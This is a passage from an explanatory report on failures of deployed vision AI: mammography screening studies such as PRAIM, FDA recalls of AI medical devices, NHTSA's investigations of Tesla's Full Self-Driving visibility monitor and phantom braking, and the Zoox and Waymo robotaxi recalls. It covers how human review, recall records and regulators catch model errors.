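People can also trust a model too little, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. A radiologist who ignores correct warnings gains nothing from them, so advising everyone to be more sceptical would not solve the problem.

Human review is therefore a stronger safeguard when the person forms an opinion before seeing the model's answer. This happens automatically when the model rejects an image, because the reviewer gets no suggested label. For other images, the software can hide the answer until the radiologist has finished reading the image.

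### A trial run without consequences for patients

Engineers can also run the model on new images in the hospital but hide its output from everyone who treats the patients. Researchers then compare the output with the usual decisions. The hidden output can't mislead anyone, but researchers also can't see how radiologists would use it.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a study of Google's mammography model. In a first test on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services, the model detected 54.1% of the cancers, including some that became apparent only later, while the first radiologist to read each mammogram had detected 43.7%. The model correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.2% for the first radiologist.

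The researchers then ran the model on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites. They found that the images or patients differed enough from the earlier data to require a new threshold. They monitored how many women the model would have recalled for further tests and adjusted the threshold during the study, according to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*.

The number of recalls is available immediately, whereas it can take years to learn whether a woman had a cancer that everyone missed. If the model would recall twice as many women as the radiologists do, its threshold is probably too low for that site. But this is only a partial check, because the model may still recall the wrong women after its threshold is adjusted to match the radiologists' number of recalls.

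### How PRAIM routed mammograms

Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 to breast screening. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which can recall the woman for further tests.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied what happened when 12 screening sites added an AI system to this process. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. The system worked as follows:

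1. After the X-rays, the system gave each examination a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it was. One model looked for clearly normal examinations, and another looked for highly suspicious ones.
2. The system tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' list of work.
3. It left about 42% unmarked because it was not confident either way. Radiologists read these without any help.
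4. It classed the remaining 1.5% as highly suspicious but did not reveal this at first. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations to be unsuspicious, the system showed an alert, called the safety net, and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the decision or keep it.
5. The consensus conference decided about recalls as usual.

The system accepted about 58% of its predictions (its coverage) and rejected the rest. The fallback was simple because two radiologists were already going to read every examination.

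The safety net appears only after a radiologist has made a decision, so it cannot distort the first reading. The normal tag is visible from the start, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that it may make use of people's tendency to trust automated advice, since radiologists may be less likely to recall a healthy woman whose examination is tagged as normal.

### What the alerts and tags achieved

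Radiologists read 260,739 of the examinations with the AI system, meaning that at least one of the two used it. The safety net had these results:

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| System classed the examination as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
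| Breast cancer found | 204 |

About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, for a total of 204 cancers. Among the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed these 204 cancers without the alerts, although the second radiologist may have caught some of them.

Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, about half of the total. Some of the women whose alerts were rejected may have had a cancer that will appear later, so the study cannot yet show how often the radiologists were right to overrule the system. People in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong advice too readily. The radiologists in this study rejected more of the advice, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

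The normal tags almost always matched the final outcome. Radiologists found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group. They recalled 1,905 women to find these cancers, or about 95 for each cancer.

However, this doesn't show how many cancers the system tagged as normal, because the count leaves out any that both radiologists also missed. The tag may have made the radiologists less attentive. In the AI group, they found 13 cancers per 100,000 tagged examinations. In the control group, where neither radiologist submitted the report with the AI system, they found 23 per 100,000 examinations that the system had classed as normal. The difference is based on only 45 cancers and could be due to chance or to differences between the radiologists, but over-reliance on the tag would produce the same pattern.

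Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal, 30 seconds on an unmarked one and 99 seconds on one with a safety-net alert. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, there would have been 56.7% fewer readings and 15% fewer recalls, and still 16.7% more cancers found in the AI group than in the control group. This calculation subtracts the cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, but it assumes that they would read the remaining examinations as before.

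### Detection and recall rates

The radiologists could choose whether to use the AI system for each examination, which makes the overall comparison difficult. Some used the AI system to read the examinations tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the others. The usual software had features that the AI system lacked for part of the study, such as enlarging all four X-rays at once. The control group therefore received more of the difficult cases.

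Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that could equally well have ended up in either group, judging by which radiologists read them and whether the system had tagged them as normal. The adjustment made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
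| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group found 17.6% more cancers than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Its recall rate was 2.5% lower, but the interval runs from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher, so the two rates may not have differed. Before adjustment, the AI group recalled more women than the control group. The finding that AI increased detection without more recalls therefore depends on the adjustment.

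Several checks support the method. In one, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI system. The placebo should make no difference, and they found a difference of 0.8%. But the interval around this estimate extends about ten percentage points in each direction, so the check does not rule out a moderate bias.

A randomised trial avoids the problem because radiologists do not choose which group each woman is in. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Eisemann and colleagues cite, the AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram. Detection rose by 20% (interval 0% to 50%), and the recall rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. The trial therefore supports the increase in detection, but not the idea that recalls stay the same. Its routing was different, so its effect on recalls may have been too.

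In the ScreenTrustCAD study, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI raised cancer detection by 4% and lowered recalls by 4%. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, kept both radiologists and used AI as an extra reader that could send a case for further review. They also found more cancers, but this arrangement can only add to the radiologists' work.

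Detecting more cancers does not necessarily help more women. More than half of the increase in PRAIM came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and that in some women never become dangerous. Detection of these cases rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to see whether fewer cancers appear between screenings. If not, some of the additional diagnoses may have led to treatment that the women did not need.

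### Recalls of AI devices

Clinical studies usually examine products that a hospital has chosen to study. Recall records cover the whole market, but they include only problems that someone noticed. In the United States, a device recall means that a manufacturer removes or corrects a product that breaks Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. Most recalls are voluntary. A software update can count as a recall, so a recalled model has not necessarily been withdrawn.

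*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted recalls among 950 AI-enabled devices up to November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, many more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 44 involved a device that was slow or stopped working. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of the device being cleared for sale. More than half were still unresolved at the end of the study, and 20 had been open for over three years.

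The count does not give the share that concerned images, but *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides an approximate figure. Of the 903 devices it covers, 43 had been recalled by August 2024, and 30 of those (70%) were radiology devices. Radiology devices made up 77% of the full set, so they were not recalled unusually often.

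Even this figure does not show how many recalls were due to a vision model. Many AI-enabled devices are scanners or other machines in which the model is only one part. Such combinations of hardware and software made up 29 of the 43 recalled devices, and 12.1% of all combined devices had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Conversely, some devices outside radiology, such as those for eye screening, also analyse images.

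Manufacturers must state the cause of a recall. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted the causes of 162 recalls:

| Stated cause | Share of recalls |
|---|---|
| Software design | 42% |
| Still under investigation | 23% |
| Device design | 8% |
| Design of the manufacturing process | 7% |
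| Control of the manufacturing process | 7% |
| Changes to the software | 4% |
| Other causes | 9% |

"Software design" could mean an ordinary programming mistake or a gap in the training images, which need very different repairs. The categories predate modern AI, and none covers a model that works on one hospital's patients but not on another's. Only seven recalls came after software changes, but they are a reminder that a correction can introduce new errors.

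Lee's and Ren's studies both found more recalls among devices without published clinical tests. In Ren's data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that testing prevents recalls. After adjusting for other device features, Ren and colleagues found only weak evidence of a higher recall risk when information about clinical studies was missing.

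### Reporting problems after release

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through a procedure that requires them to be substantially equivalent to an existing product but does not require evidence that they help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports 1,357 cleared devices, 78% of them for radiology. Because devices are tested so little before release, much depends on what happens afterwards.

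Current systems mainly collect reports of problems. In the United States, manufacturers must report adverse events to the FDA's MAUDE database, and doctors and nurses can do so voluntarily. In the European Union, manufacturers must issue a field safety notice when they correct a safety problem, and national authorities publish these notices on their websites.

Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the notices from 18 European countries and found no report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Of the 16 devices with reports in both sources, 8 had been recalled, so the reports are informative when they exist. The most common problems among recalled devices involved how people used them (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10), and a device could have more than one problem.

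Reporting systems can easily miss a vision model's errors. If a model calls a cancer normal and the radiologist agrees, nobody may notice the error until the cancer is found years later, and even then they may not connect it with the model. A low number of reports can therefore mean either that a model is reliable or that nobody is checking it.

Registries such as the one run by the American College of Radiology can help because they collect results continuously, not only after an incident. Brant and colleagues go further and recommend that companies publish how their models perform in use, as Brant's own audit did, although they acknowledge the expense. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies new evidence. The manufacturer would then have to show that its model still works, whereas now a model can stay in use until someone discovers that it is failing.

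## Investigations and recalls of automated vehicles

Much of what the public knows about vision failures on US roads comes from the records of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA begins an investigation with a preliminary evaluation, which it can close or upgrade to an engineering analysis. This second stage is more detailed and may end in a recall. Companies also file recalls voluntarily. As with medical devices, a recall may involve only a software update, and the vehicles may stay in service throughout.

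### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates a car, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 based on four crashes (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In each, a car using FSD crashed after entering an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. NHTSA learned of the crashes because companies have to report certain crashes to the agency.

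On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one. Seven of the nine came from crash reports or the media, and two from Tesla. NHTSA's account suggests this sequence:

1. Glare, fog or dust obscures the view of the cameras. The car can clear rain with its wipers and light up a dark road, but it cannot remove these obstructions.
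2. FSD loses track of a vehicle ahead or never detects it. NHTSA reports this for all the further crashes that it found in Tesla's responses.
3. The degradation detection system does not notice the poor visibility, or notices it too late.
4. The driver gets no alert, or gets one only just before the crash.
5. The driver does not take over in time.

FSD needs a separate check on visibility because a vehicle that it never detects has no confidence score. The check also has to alert the driver early. At 60 miles an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 90 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in a little over three seconds at that speed. An alert one second before the car hits a stationary vehicle would leave the driver no time to start braking.

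In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA investigators write that the drivers may not have realised that FSD could no longer detect hazards properly, or that they were responsible for intervening.

### An update that might have affected three crashes

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

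Even if Tesla is right, an earlier or clearer alert might not have prevented those three crashes, and the update would not have affected the other six. The estimate also leaves out any negative flips, in which only the old version would have warned the driver, because all nine crashes happened without the update. NHTSA is concerned about both versions and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

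Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call, which NHTSA cites, that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In the July letter, NHTSA asks for a technical description of the method, the test results and a list of the cars that use it. The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system.

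Many of the other questions concern the monitor's performance:

| NHTSA asks for | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| True and false alarms, correct and missed detections, and the threshold | How well the monitor recognises poor visibility |
| Time from when an obstruction comes into view to its recognition, the alert and any disengagement | Whether a driver has time to respond |
| Number of training images with fog, glare and dust | Whether the training data has a gap |
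| Changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and their side effects | Whether fewer false alarms came with more missed hazards |
| Monthly mileage with FSD, with other assistance and with manual driving | How common the crashes are per mile |

The letter also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying but real warnings easier to miss.

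Tesla says drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. Tesla also states in a website footnote that FSD requires active supervision. But in its letter, NHTSA quotes other public statements and asks whether each is accurate, including one from Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one from its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has less reason to watch the road in fog. Even experts can rely too much on a system, as the radiologists did when they followed wrong suggestions.

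Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those on the individual crashes, the alerts and false braking. The extension is the latest step in the public file, which contains no recall or closure.

The nine crashes don't show how often the monitor works, because there is no crash to report when it warns a driver in time and the driver takes over. The same nine crashes could result from a monitor missing nine of 100 dangerous situations or nine of 100,000. The crash file therefore includes part of the monitor's residual hazard and none of its safety gain. It may also omit some crashes, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

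### Braking with nothing ahead

Tesla drivers have also reported the opposite error, in which a car brakes for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an investigation into 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA opened it in February 2022 after owners complained of "phantom braking" while using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD. Cars traveling at highway speed typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds. Many complaints described braking on sunny days with shadows on the road.

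The investigation collected about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, roughly one for every 27 cars, and none described a collision. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. If a car steadily loses 15 miles an hour over two seconds, a vehicle behind it that keeps its speed gets about seven metres closer. At 65 miles an hour, a vehicle one second behind has a gap of 29 metres, so its driver would normally have room to respond.

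Complaints about the braking rose from 99 to 314 in the seven weeks before the investigation opened. Tesla released software updates to address it in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably explain part of this fall. NHTSA also found that complaints rose around public events such as a recall and the opening of the investigation, so fading publicity may have contributed. The file gives no mileage, so it does not show how often the braking happened per mile before or after the updates.

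NHTSA signed the closure on 29 June 2026 and announced it in July. It cited the low demonstrated hazard and required no recall, but said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect. The cars stayed in use while the case was open.

Some of Tesla's data on the braking was consistent with a link to the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which also preceded the visibility crashes. This does not show that one fault caused both problems. The two cases show how differently regulators can treat errors, since they closed the investigation into thousands of reports of harmless braking but deepened the one into nine crashes.

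False braking can cause harm. NHTSA also investigated sudden braking by robotaxis from Amazon-owned Zoox after other vehicles hit them from behind. The investigation ended in a recall.

### A fire scene hidden by smoke

Robotaxis have no driver to warn, so the company has to provide the fallback. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox described how one of its empty vehicles approached a fire scene on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke obscured the scene, and there were no cones around it. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Afterwards, emergency crews put out cones that blocked two of the three lanes.

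Zoox reported the event to NHTSA five days later, as required by the programme that exempts its vehicles from some rules. It found no similar event in its records and no injuries. The filing describes a perception failure in which the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox left the form's space for the cause blank, so the filing does not explain why the software missed the smoke.

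Zoox decided on a recall on 7 July. It first strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires, then released new software to all 105 vehicles on 15 July. The filing mentions no general pause in service. The strengthened measures were useful immediately, but they could only cover fires that Zoox knew about, so the software also has to work at fires that nobody has reported yet.

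It will be hard to tell from road experience alone whether the correction worked. The faulty software had been on the road for 58 days before the event. If such events happened at random about once every two months, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the next two months even if the update did nothing. Tests with simulated or staged smoke could provide evidence sooner, but the filing includes no test results.

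Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official told companies to address a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers.

### Floodwater that the car detected

A vehicle can also respond badly to a hazard it has recognised. On 20 April 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it.

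The fault was in the decision to slow down but not stop after the car detected possible deep water. A better detector would not have helped, and a monitor that checks only the car's perception would have missed the fault.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather information and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Service continued elsewhere. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall in May, which covered 3,791 vehicles.

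### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's next recall involved both perception and decision-making. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes two groups of events that its safety committee reviewed. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

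The filing attributes the Phoenix events to faulty recognition. It lists two possible causes for the Bay Area events, and both may apply. The software may not have recognised the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. These causes need different repairs, because better recognition would not help a car that detects the cones but drives between them to avoid another hazard.

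Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. It restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area events. Its cars kept serving ordinary streets in the meantime, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

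The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones and give them higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is less disruptive than leaving the freeway, so the software can do it on weaker evidence, just as Chow's rule allows more rejections when the penalty for each is lower. Waymo also improved its information about planned construction and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

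### The same problem in the autumn

The problem continued after the correction. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. In a separate incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto a freeway shoulder to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. A video of a Waymo trying to pass officers also spread on social media.

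California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department found the cars endangered the public because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets but continued service on ordinary streets.

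Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. At the end of the month it still had no final remedy and was only keeping the cars off freeways. Waymo issued a second recall on the same day as the first, for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had already corrected that problem with a software update.

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes a statement that a car "may inadvertently enter and continue driving" in a closed lane. It is unclear from this wording whether the car fails to recognise the closure or recognises it and makes a bad decision. Waymo's and Zoox's cars also use radar and laser sensors, so even a failure of perception may not come from a camera model.

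The incident counts before and after the June update are not enough to judge its effect, because neither comes with the number of freeway miles driven. The June filing describes 13 entries into construction zones in 38 days, and the November recall describes 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days. The rate per mile fell by only about 15% if Waymo drove the same distance in both periods, but by more than half if it drove twice as far in the autumn. The restrictions in the spring also reduced the cars' exposure, and the two recalls may not count the same kinds of event.

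All 13 spring incidents happened on three days, probably because cars with the same software make the same mistake when they reach the same closure. Shared software makes a fault more dangerous, but it also means that the first failure can serve as a warning for the whole fleet. If Waymo had restricted freeway trips in Phoenix after the single entry on 11 April, it might have prevented the five on 19 April.

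Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Like the stop-sign detector in snow, the cars could still fail often at closed lanes without changing that figure much, because closed lanes make up few of their miles.

The speed of the response varied widely between the robotaxi cases. The times below run from the first event in each filing or report:

| Case | Failure attributed to | Time to restriction | Time to new software |
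|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, smoke | Perception | At least 17 days | 25 days |
| Waymo, floodwater | Decision | Same day | None when filed, after 16 days |
| Waymo, construction zones | Perception, decisions or both | About 9 days in Phoenix, 1 day in the Bay Area | 66 days until installation began |
| Waymo, closed lanes in autumn | Not clear | 41 days until California's ban | None after 60 days |

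The company can restrict when and where its cars drive without knowing why the software failed, as long as it knows which conditions to avoid. A map can include planned construction and a weather service can warn of floods, but neither can show in advance where police will slow traffic. Until the software handles such scenes reliably, the company can be sure of avoiding them on freeways only by keeping its cars off freeways.
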